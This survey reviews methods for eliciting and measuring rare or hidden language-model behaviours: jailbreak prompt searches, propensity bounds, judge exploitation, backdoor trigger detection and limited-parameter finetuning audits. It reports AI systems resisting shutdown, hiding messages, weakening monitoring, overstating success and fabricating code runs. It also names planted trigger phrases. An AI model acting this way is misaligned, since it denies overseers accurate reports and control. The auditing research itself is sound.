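Here φ scores how well the pair fits the behaviour sought, and f(x) is what the model writes if it always picks its likeliest next token. A search can't follow gradients through that condition, so they replaced it with a reward for likely outputs:

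maximize φ(x, o) + λ·log p(o | x)

The search changes one token of the prompt or output at a time. It ranks all possible tokens with a quick approximation of the score, then computes the exact score for the best few. Including the output in the search helps with rare behaviours, because the search can construct an output that shows the behaviour and look for a prompt that produces it.

An automated search found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to write toxic statements about celebrities, but few people would write prompts like these. One search for French prompts with English continuations returned "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued with "is of the poor". The search objectives relied partly on models that score each word separately, so French words could score well without forming a sentence. However, prompts that caused failures in GPT-2 often caused similar ones in the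 larger GPT-3, so these shared failures are unlikely to be quirks of one network's weights.

The condition f(x) = o also doesn't show how often the model would produce the output. Suppose an output has three tokens, and each is the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.4. The model will produce this output every time if it always picks the most likely token, but in only 0.4³ = 6.4% of responses if it samples tokens according to their probabilities.

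Optimized jailbreak strings get a chat model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. They draw the model's attention away from the request and are often gibberish. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that real users are unlikely to produce such strings, so they search for categories of user queries instead. A category covers many wordings, so it is more likely than any single string to appear in ordinary use.

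### Models trained to write prompts

Li and colleagues wanted prompts that people can read and that don't all rely on the same trick. Their investigator is a language model that writes prompts for a chosen behaviour or exact output. They first gave the target model ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the response. They then rewarded it for prompts that made the chosen output y more likely. The full objective is

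average of log p(y | x) + β₁·(variety of the prompts) − β₂·(surprise of the prompts)

Variety is high when the investigator spreads its choices over many prompts, and the surprise term penalizes improbable text, as it does in ADAPT.

The variety term matters because a search can find prompts that work but reveal little about the model. To make a model write "over the lazy dog", an investigator can tell it to repeat those words or can begin "The quick brown fox jumps". Both work, but the request to repeat shows only that the model follows instructions. Some training runs produced mostly such requests, so Li and colleagues trained investigators in rounds and penalized the prompts that earlier investigators favoured. After requests to repeat were penalized, the next investigator learned to start with a topic or summary that leads naturally to the output.

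When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator generates each prompt with probability proportional to p(x)·p(y | x), where p(x) is the probability that the target assigns to the prompt. Suppose the request to repeat works 99% of the time and has p(x) = 10⁻¹², while the fox opening works 90% of the time and has p(x) = 10⁻⁸. A search for the highest success rate would return the request to repeat, but the ideal investigator would generate the fox opening about 9,000 times as often.

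Including p(x) in the search makes the prompts more natural, but p(x) measures the probability the target model assigns to a text, not how often users send it. A paragraph from a Victorian novel may score well, although few people start a chat with one. A prompt can therefore meet the search's readability constraint without being realistic.

Li and colleagues also took strange behaviours from a psychology manual and elicited them more than 80% of the time. Like their hallucination rate, this figure mainly measures how good the investigators are at eliciting behaviours.

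### A lower bound for rare behaviour

Training an investigator this way is difficult when the behaviour is very rare. If a hundred attempts with each of two prompts all fail, both prompts get the same reward, even if one is a hundred times more likely to work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, dealt with this by sampling responses from a separate *proposal model* that shows the behaviour more often (Schwettmann, 2025, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*). The lab then adjusted the reward for how likely the target model is to write each response.

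Transluce calls the result the propensity bound. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's careers page, *3b1b Talent*, the bound is a lower limit on "how often and how much" a model's responses meet a written description. Transluce used it to train investigators against versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

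Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the form of the reward. The judge's score S(x, y) is 0 for a perfect example of the behaviour and negative for anything less, and λ sets how heavily lower scores count against a response. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target writes response y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the probability that the proposal model does. We want to know

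log of the average of exp(λS) over responses from p

If the judge answers only yes or no, and "no" gets a very low score, this is practically the log of the probability that the target shows the behaviour.

We can compute the same average from the proposal model's responses if we multiply each one by p/q, which corrects for how much more often q writes it. The log of an average is never less than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), so

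log average over p of exp(λS) ≥ average over q of [ λS + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x) ]

The right-hand side is the propensity bound.

For example, suppose the target can show a behaviour through response A, with probability 0.001, or response B, with probability 0.003. The true rate is 0.004. If the proposal model writes A and B equally often, the bound is

½·log(0.001/0.5) + ½·log(0.003/0.5) = log 0.00346

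which is only slightly too low. If it writes only A, the bound falls to log 0.001. If it writes A a quarter of the time and B three quarters, as the target does when it shows the behaviour, the bound is exactly log 0.004. A poor proposal model therefore makes the behaviour look rarer than it is. But this guarantee applies only to the average. In the equal mixture, a single sample of B gives log(0.003/0.5) = log 0.006, which is above the true value.

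The bound helps the search because it can rank prompts that have never succeeded. If one prompt works once in a million attempts and another once in ten thousand, the logs of their success rates are −13.8 and −9.2, so the investigator can learn to prefer the second. As the investigator improves, ordinary responses from the target also become useful. Burzyński and colleagues describe a version that samples one response from each model, takes the larger of the two rewards and subtracts log 2. The subtraction keeps the result a lower bound, since half the larger of two positive numbers is never more than their average.

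Training averages the bound over prompts that the investigator writes because they elicit the behaviour. So the bound can underestimate the rate for those prompts and still be far above the rate for prompts that users write. Schwettmann acknowledges that these methods don't show how likely the situations are in the real world, and suggests measuring behaviour on real user data or building realistic simulations of users.

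### Are the examples typical?

Even for a single prompt, a search may find an unusual form of a behaviour. The bound is exact only when the proposal model shows the behaviour in the same ways and proportions as the target. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how little compute researchers need to build such a model.

They sampled 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to each of 20 prompts from real users. They searched these billion responses for seven behaviours that a text pattern can detect, such as swearing or including a Chinese character, and found examples of behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. They then compared these real examples with ones from faster methods, including special system prompts, steering vectors and several kinds of training.

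No method was accurate while using little compute. Choosing system prompts and adding steering vectors hardly improved after about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving, but it needed about a million runs to catch up, mostly to find the examples. In one comparison, the fine-tuned model gave real examples a probability typically about 22 times too low. A model with a selected system prompt took far less compute to build, but it gave them a probability about 80 billion times too low.

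The test uses only one small model and responses of at most 50 tokens, but Xun and colleagues expect methods that perform poorly here to do worse in harder settings. If they are right, a search that uses little compute can show that a behaviour occurs while giving a poor idea of what it usually looks like.

### Thirteen hundred strange behaviours

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest public collection of such results. It contains more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and over 175,000 transcripts from a search for unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. One of the two search methods used access to a model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested prompts in large numbers.

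Many of the prompts look like things people might write. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Inkling made a sexual advance to someone who had asked how to clean grout. Nemotron 3 Ultra, asked for a ritual to seal a friendship, described one involving serious self-injury. In another pattern, models made up a user's name.

After the search, Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The rates ranged from about 1% to nearly every response. Resampling is necessary because a search favours prompts that happened to produce the behaviour often when they were tested. Suppose 1,000 prompts each produce a behaviour 1% of the time, and a researcher tries each prompt ten times. About four of them will show the behaviour at least twice, an apparent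 rate of 20% or more. With enough new samples, the estimate for those prompts will fall to about 1%.

Resampling corrects for the selection of lucky responses but not for the selection of prompts. A resampled rate of 30% means that the model responds this way to such prompts 30% of the time. It doesn't show how many users write such prompts or how deeply rooted the behaviour is in the model. Finetuning would be a better check of how deeply rooted it is. Still, a model that makes a sexual advance in even 1% of its answers to a question about grout has a fault that its developers would want to fix.

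### When the search exploits the judge

A search for bad behaviour can instead find responses that the judge wrongly classifies as bad. An early judge for *WeirdChat* counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm, though people also ice bruises. Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated searches often exploit such errors, especially when the real behaviour is hard to elicit.

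A judge that is accurate on ordinary responses can still be wrong about most of what a search finds. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one response out of 100,000, and the judge flags every real case but also one harmless response in 1,000. In a million responses, it will flag 10 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its flags are wrong. A search makes this worse because it looks for prompts whose responses are flagged often. If the judge wrongly flags harmless advice about ice, and that advice is much easier to elicit than harmful advice, the search will find prompts about ice.

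The propensity bound has the same weakness because it uses the judge's score. If the judge gives advice about ice the top score, the bound will still be a correct lower limit on how often the judge scores the model's responses highly, but it may not measure self-harm at all.

To repair their judges, Chowdhury and colleagues broke each description into yes-or-no questions. In each round, a person labelled transcripts that the search had found using the current draft of the questions, and a language model revised the questions where the judge disagreed with the person. The rounds continued until the judge and the person agreed consistently. This targets the errors that the search exploits. It probably does less about real cases that the judge misses, because a search tends to discard responses with low scores.

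### Prompts unrelated to the task

Even when the judge is right and the prompt is readable, something other than the prompt's apparent meaning may cause the behaviour. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that change a model's answers without mentioning the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates based on features such as persona, tone or ritual. A filter rejected any that used forbidden words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. The search tested the rest, rewrote the five best into new candidates, and repeated this for three rounds.

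The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions, including school mathematics, medicine and murder mysteries. PromptWizard is a program that writes prompts designed for each task.

| Model | Standard step-by-step prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84% | 39.61% | 42.74% |
| Llama model | 35.93% | 34.12% | 37.70% |
| Olmo model | 49.35% | 58.13% | 57.77% |
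| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.79% | 67.99% | 73.24% |

Some of the improvement may come from the form of the answers. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored from 47% to 83% with seven standard prompts, while the Olmo model reached almost 90% with an unrelated prompt. The large Qwen model can probably do the arithmetic. A prompt that imposes a strict ritual or format may only lead it to finish its answer in a form the scoring program accepts.

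The searches also found prompts that made models choose the first option, give wrong answers, or answer with an even or prime number. These usually worked better than a direct instruction, but some were related to the goal. For wrong answers, Batorski and colleagues told the prompt writer to evoke misdirection, and for the first option they used themes of coming first.

Batorski and colleagues conclude from tests on other models and tasks that the prompts exploit very specific interactions between a model, a set of questions and a prompt. But their results suggest that a prompt doesn't always have to be specific to one set of questions. On Qwen3.5-27B, a single prompt for all seven sets did as well as separate prompts (73.26%), though on the Olmo model it did worse (53.61% against 57.77%).

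These results are good evidence that models are fragile, and a reason not to read too much into an optimized prompt. If a search returns a story about a lonely sailor and the model then behaves badly, the loneliness may not be the cause. To find out, we would need to change the story and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Finding out which features matter

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for agents in simulated workplaces. It gives the example of a model that resists shutdown in a carefully designed scenario. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may exploit a lack of robustness that would let researchers manipulate the model into doing almost anything. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps distinguish these explanations.

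The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users wouldn't want, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting it down. They varied 12 features independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing a goal, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and its users'. The other six included the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions about how independently to act. They then fitted the formula

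odds of the behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where b depends on the model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. If a feature doubles the odds, it raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour. Where stating a goal or introducing a conflict had a clear effect, it increased the behaviour in 92% of cases. This held across models and scenarios, so it is reasonable evidence of a general tendency. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences.

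A change in how often a model does something doesn't show why it does it, though. In one scenario, recent Claude models often failed to send an email opposing an urgent purchase when their goals conflicted, but almost never failed when there was no conflict. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first, which may be a sensible response to a conflict.

Searching for a scenario that produces bad behaviour can also spoil this kind of experiment. Suppose a researcher keeps rewriting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the researcher selected that exact wording for its high rate, and almost any change is likely to lower it. Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify their scenarios because they at first saw almost no bad behaviour.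 They reduced the problem by testing their modifications on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models, which makes their comparisons between features fairer. But they acknowledge that they still optimized the scenarios to produce bad behaviour, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

The same approach works for prompts from an investigator. Schwettmann mentions preliminary work at Transluce that varies features of these prompts one at a time to see how each affects the response.

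### From a rate per prompt to a rate in use

To find out how often a behaviour occurs in practice, we need to know how often people write each prompt:

rate in use = sum over all prompts x of P(a user writes x) × P(the behaviour, given x)

Suppose a search finds a kind of prompt that produces a dangerous answer 40% of the time, and one conversation in ten million contains such a prompt. These prompts would then cause a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 25 million. A developer who tested 10,000 ordinary conversations would almost certainly miss the failure, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would give about four such answers every day. The search is useful because it finds this failure, but reporting 40% as the model's failure rate in ordinary use would overstate the rate by a factor of ten million.

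Some behaviours are unacceptable even when they are rare. Xun and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. An auditor who wants to prevent such an incident needs to know that it can happen, but may not need to know exactly how often.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of test queries to forecast whether a rare behaviour will appear over billions of requests. It estimates the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then bases the forecast on the largest of these probabilities. This can reveal a risk before the behaviour has appeared, since a query with a one in 1,000 chance of producing it will usually not do so in a single try. But a forecast about ordinary use needs queries that resemble ordinary use.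 If a search selected the queries for their effect, the largest probabilities mainly reflect how good the search was.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that writes many scenarios for a behaviour the researcher chooses, then measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. The tool reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. Its rates are therefore useful for comparing models on the same kind of scenario, but they still depend on which scenarios the tool writes.

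Records of real use avoid this problem, but the rates of misbehavior in them also vary with who is using the model and for what. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined about 8,600 transcripts of people working with coding agents. In a public collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of transcripts, and seriously overstated their success in 1.8%. In transcripts from Transluce's staff, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups may have used different agents or given them different kinds of work, and these rates don't show which explains the gap.

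## Measuring how much optimization a behaviour needs

A search that adjusts vectors or weights has far more freedom than a prompt search, which can only choose words, and with enough freedom it can make a model produce almost anything. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a single vector to place before its input. With the right vector, the model correctly predicted more than 99% of the tokens in texts of up to 1,568 tokens. Some of these texts were fan fiction published after the model's release, so it can't have memorised them. The method also worked on up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. As with the steering vectors that made GPT-2 write chosen sentences, finding a vector that produces a behaviour is little evidence that the behaviour was already in the model.

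The amount of information the optimizer had to supply is more informative. Kuratov and colleagues measured, in bits, how much the vector improved the model's prediction of each text. At the vector's limit, the improvement was about 4,900 bits for passages from books, 4,800 for fan fiction and 4,500 for random words. The vector could produce longer passages of prose than of random words because the model can predict part of ordinary prose by itself. This suggests limiting the optimizer and comparing how much optimization different behaviours, or different models, require. A behaviour that requires very little is more likely to have been in the model already.

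### Counting trained input vectors

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes a measure of this kind. A *soft prompt* is a short series of trained vectors inserted among the vectors for the input's tokens, and it need not match any words. The distance to a capability is the smallest number of vectors that brings the model up to a chosen standard:

C = min{ n : L(n) ≤ T }

Here L(n) is the model's average surprisal on the right answers when it is given a trained soft prompt of n vectors, and T is the standard. When there is no obvious standard, Nordby looks for the point where adding vectors stops helping.

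The table shows the average surprise of a small model, Pythia 160M, on three tasks.

| Vectors in the soft prompt | Repeating a one-token string | Finding a path across a small board | Predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.673 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.593 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.611 | 1.01 |

By this measure, repetition needs little optimization and chess needs a lot. The chess figure was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91, but the model struggled to write legal moves. The longer prompts had probably made it better at imitating chess notation more than at playing chess.

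On the path task, 64 vectors did slightly worse than 16, although a longer prompt can hold more information. Nordby suspects training stopped too early, since limited computing power kept most prompts from converging. A measured distance is therefore an upper bound, which better training might lower. Kuratov and colleagues' results also suggest this. They got Pythia 410M to reproduce 96 tokens of a book from one vector, while Nordby's single vector for the same model did badly at getting it to repeat a nine-token phrase. The tasks differ, because Nordby's vector had to work after many different texts, but the gap is large.

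Nordby prefers soft prompts to finetuning (further training of the model's weights) because changing weights can add capabilities the model never had. This is an advantage, but a vector can also add a lot of new information. Nordby calls a behaviour "natural" to the model if one vector is enough to produce it. That conclusion is unreliable when the behaviour is a fixed text, which the vector could store. It is more reliable when the prompt has to work on thousands of boards it wasn't trained on, because a vector can't store all those answers.

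### Eliciting a skill or teaching one

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have sometimes elicited capabilities from a model long after its release. Developers would like to know in advance which capabilities a little finetuning could bring out and which the model would have to learn.

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and colleagues finetuned only a small number of randomly chosen parameters (weights) in each model. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully finetuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold at most 1,600 bits, which is very little for a general skill such as reasoning, so most of what the task needed was probably already in the model.

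Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure instead how many bits of useful information a model takes from its training examples:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th answer just before it trains on that answer, and L_final is its average loss on new examples after training. Suppose two models start with a loss of 4 bits and end with an L_final of 1 bit. If the first model's losses on four successive answers are 4, 1, 1 and 1, its EDL is 3 bits. If the second's are 4, 4, 3 and 2, its EDL is 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 bits. The second model had to learn three times as much from its examples to make the same improvement.

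One example can be enough when a model only has to select among abilities it already has. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" can all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", depending on the task. A model that can already give all three may need just one example to learn which kind of answer to give. By contrast, if a task depends on many separate facts that the model hasn't learned, the model needs at least one example of each fact.

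In a more direct test, they also report that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for a related task by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026) likewise reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform equally well.

EDL depends on the training algorithm, so it is only comparable between runs that use the same one. Format matters too, because if every answer has to begin "The answer is", a model will improve quickly at first just by learning those words. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

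### Training a fraction of the parameters

An auditor may also want to know whether a model tends to do something that it is clearly able to do. Almost any chat model can write an angry message if someone asks for one, but that doesn't mean it is inclined to shout at users. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to detect such tendencies from how easily a model learns the behaviour. Their method has five steps:

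1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant blatantly showing the behaviour. The examples don't need to include the situation that triggers it.
2. Choose a fraction p of the trainable parameters at random, and finetune only those on the examples, usually for 100 steps.
3. At regular intervals, have the model answer prompts that weren't in the training data, and have a judge score how strongly each answer shows the behaviour.
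4. Repeat this for several values of p, including 100%.
5. Run the same procedure on control models that are believed not to have the behaviour, or on the same model with control behaviours that it is believed not to have.

Some behaviours are hard to learn even with every parameter available, so they divide each score by the score at full training:

R(p) = score after training a fraction p / score after training all the parameters

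They call this ratio, R, *recovered elicitability*. If a model scores 32 with 5% of the parameters trained and 50 with all of them trained, R is 0.64. For the larger models, p is a fraction of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed.

A simple formula shows why both too little and too much training hide the difference between models. Suppose the score is 100·p²/(p² + h²), where p is in percent and h is the percentage at which the score reaches 50. Let h be 2 for a model with the hidden behaviour and 20 for a control. At p = 0.2%, the scores are 1 and 0, because neither model has learned much. At p = 5%, they are 86 and 6. At p = 100%, they are 100 and 96, because full training has taught the behaviour to both. R always equals 1 at full training, so it doesn't reflect even this remaining difference.

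The best fraction varies and isn't known in advance. It was between 3% and 10% for most of the models that Kane and colleagues built, and between 10% and 20% for another set. An auditor should choose the range of fractions before testing, because the largest of many gaps may be due to chance. The percentages also depend on the size of the adapter, since 10% of one adapter contains as many parameters as 5% of an adapter twice as large on the same model.

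### Models with planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues first trained five *model organisms*, models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. Each was a version of Qwen3-8B that misbehaved only when its system prompt said that nobody would review its responses. The five behaviours were to validate flawed arguments, ignore risks, leave tasks unfinished, argue against the shutdown of AI systems, and recommend short-term pleasures over better long-term choices. In one training prompt, a user who had not exercised for 12 years asked for hotel advice for a marathon the next month. The risk-ignoring organism learned to recommend a hotel near the start line without mentioning the danger. Each organism had a control model trained on the same kind of prompts, but always with good responses.

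Ten attacks designed to draw out the hidden behaviour failed to distinguish the organisms from their controls. But the judge counted a response only if it acknowledged, described or explained the behaviour, so the comparison shows that the organisms didn't disclose it. A test with varied system prompts might still have caught them misbehaving.

When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. This may be partly because the controls had learned to behave well even under the system prompts that triggered the organisms. A second experiment avoided that problem by training each organism on all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the five recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour but not the others. The fifth, which left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behaviour,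 and an auditor without a control model would probably have missed it.

They then tested seven models from AuditBench, a set of model organisms that other researchers built from Qwen3-14B. This time the examples showed a behaviour related to the hidden behaviour rather than the hidden behaviour itself. The examples for an organism that was sceptical of AI laws showed an assistant dismissing safety checks and urging rapid deployment, and those for an organism that refused to help people harm animals showed an assistant replacing the meat in users' menus with plants. All seven organisms learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B did, most clearly with 10–20% of the adapter.

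The seven organisms were the ones that passed a screening of 13. To pass, an organism had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The result therefore does not cover fainter behaviours, which an auditor is more likely to miss. The organisms had also received extra training that Qwen3-14B had not, which might have made them easier to change in any direction. Training each organism on the other six sets of examples would test this.

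### Distress in Gemma and fabricated results in Qwen

Ordinary open-weight models are a more realistic test because nobody planted the behaviour. Other researchers had found that Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. Kane and colleagues finetuned all three on distressed responses to puzzles. Gemma needed 15–25% of the adapter to express as much apparent distress as it did with full training. The other two did not reach their full-training levels with 25% or less.

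They also trained Gemma on two control behaviours, answering in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. With 5% of the adapter, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both controls. Part of the 0.89 comes from distress that Gemma already showed before training. It scored 15 before training, 35 after training 5% of the adapter and 39 after full training, so R would have been about 0.38 with no training. Counting only the increase from training gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15), or about 0.83. The score during full training also peaked at 61 after 20 steps before falling to 39, and dividing by that peak would give 0.57. The controls stayed near zero under every calculation, so the difference between distress and the controls is more reliable than the exact value of R for distress.

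*WeirdChat* provided the comparison for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its prompt search had found that this model sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. The search had found no prompts that make the model lash out at users in roughly a million attempts, and none that make it recommend hard drugs in roughly 920,000. Before finetuning, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviours. The table shows the results with 5% of the adapter.

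| Behaviour | Did the prompt search find it? | Recovered elicitability at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have run code | Yes | 0.64 |
| Lashing out in anger | No | 0.00 |
| Recommending hard drugs | No | 0.00 |

Angry responses first appeared with 10% of the adapter (R = 0.24) and drug recommendations with 15% (R = 0.11).

The agreement between two such different methods is encouraging, but the test is small. A method that ranked the three behaviours at random would put the right one first a third of the time. There was also no control model. Fabricated results may be easy for any model to learn, because they look much like a normal helpful answer about code, whereas anger and drug recommendations go against what developers usually train chat models to do. The examples also came from different models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the ones about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the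 other two sets. Running the same three sets on a model that doesn't fabricate results would help separate these explanations.

### Other reasons a behaviour may be easy to learn

Some behaviours are easy to learn because of how networks generalise. Finetuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it give villainous answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) finds that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general one is a more stable and efficient solution. A comment on *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier forum post about this work, suggests that this is because a change of personality can be the same for every input, while a conditional behaviour also requires the model to detect the condition. If so,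 a model might quickly learn to be generally unpleasant even if it had no hidden tendency to be.

Limiting the parameters may itself affect what a model learns. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (FAR.AI, 2025) varied the size of the LoRA adapter by changing its rank from 2 to 512, and misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. Gemma's distress followed a similar pattern, ending at 42–51 with 10–25% of the adapter but only 39 with all of it. The controls have the same limit, so this is a bigger problem for the scores than for the comparisons, but a limit could still favour some kinds of behaviour over others.

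Superficial features of the data can also make learning look fast. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers normalised the data while preserving its meaning, they could again push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They conclude that the changes may partly reflect artefacts of the datasets and the evaluation. Differences in length or style between two sets of examples could likewise make learning look fast in limited-parameter finetuning.

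Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often their method gives false positives or false negatives, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. An auditor could estimate the false positive rate by testing many control behaviours, with examples matched for length, style and source. If only two out of a hundred controls were as easy to learn as the suspected behaviour, the auditor would have good reason to investigate further, but if thirty were, the result would mean little.

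The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can only check for behaviours an auditor has already thought of. The AuditBench results suggest that the examples don't have to match exactly, but nobody has measured how close they need to be. A positive result also doesn't show when the behaviour occurs. An auditor could learn that Gemma is prone to distress without learning that the distress takes several turns of conversation to appear. To find that out, the auditor would still need a prompt search or records of real use.

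## What optimized evidence can support in an audit

What a striking prompt, direction or finetuning result proves about a model depends on whether the auditor wants to claim existence, mechanism, propensity or absence. The last column of the table gives the error most likely to invalidate each claim, though any of these errors can affect the other claims.

| Claim | What an optimized result provides | What the auditor has to add | Main danger |
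|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | One example | Fresh samples, and a person to read them | The search exploited the judge |
| Mechanism | A hypothesis | Comparisons with other interventions, and a prediction about natural inputs | The search exploited the model, for example through a dormant pathway |
| Propensity | Situations worth sampling | A sample from a stated range of situations | The auditor reported the best of many attempts |
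| Absence | A search that found nothing | Evidence that the same search finds behaviours known to be there | The developer altered the model to mislead the tool |

The weak point of an existence claim is the judge, which may accept a model's statements about itself as true. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered models with a vector meant to make them more honest, and the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. Such a confession shows that the vector can produce confessions, but the auditor has to observe the behavior itself to show that the model does what it confessed to.

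### Searching for a trigger that someone planted

Researchers can test how much a search proves beyond existence by planting something for it to find. A *backdoor* is a dormant pathway that someone deliberately trains into a model, producing a behaviour only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, a model names capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but it agrees with the user when the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". Because the researchers know the trigger, they can tell whether a search found it or found something else that produces the same behaviour.

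*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes how Casper and colleagues compared interpretability tools for image classifiers in 2023. They planted 12 triggers that people could recognise and measured how well each tool helped crowdworkers discover them. They call this a basic sanity check because natural faults may not resemble planted ones.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tried the same with language models. The organisers trained a model to write 100 different target texts, each in response to any of ten triggers. Contestants were given all 100 targets, but they had the triggers for only 20 and had to work out the rest. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports two scores for the winning team, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The team scored 0.987 on how closely the model's output matched the target when given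 a submitted trigger, and 0.167 on how closely the submitted triggers matched the wording of the planted ones. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on the second measure.

The winners could thus make the model write almost any target, but learned next to nothing about how the organisers had tampered with it. A search that started from a planted trigger could often find a better string nearby. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a contestant's account, expresses doubt that such methods are suitable for reliable audits. That doubt is justified if the auditor wants to prove tampering, but if the auditor only wants to know whether some input produces a dangerous text, a successful search answers the question.

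Another competition produced both outcomes on a single model. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) planted a different phrase in each of five chat models. Each phrase made its model comply with harmful requests. On the fourth model, one contestant recovered the planted phrase, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly. Another team found a string that shared no token with it and worked better, lowering the average safety score to −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted phrase. On the other four models, nobody found a string that worked better than the planted phrase.

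Random strings also lowered the average score, from 2.78 to −0.50 on the first model but only from 2.56 to 2.38 on the second. An auditor who compared a string found by the search with no string at all would therefore overestimate the search's effect on the first model. The two best teams also narrowed their searches by comparing the five models with one another, which an auditor with only one model can't do.

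### Recovery rates and false alarms in 2026

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. It gets a model to reproduce training text, collects fragments that keep recurring, and tests which of them affect the model the way triggers usually do. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

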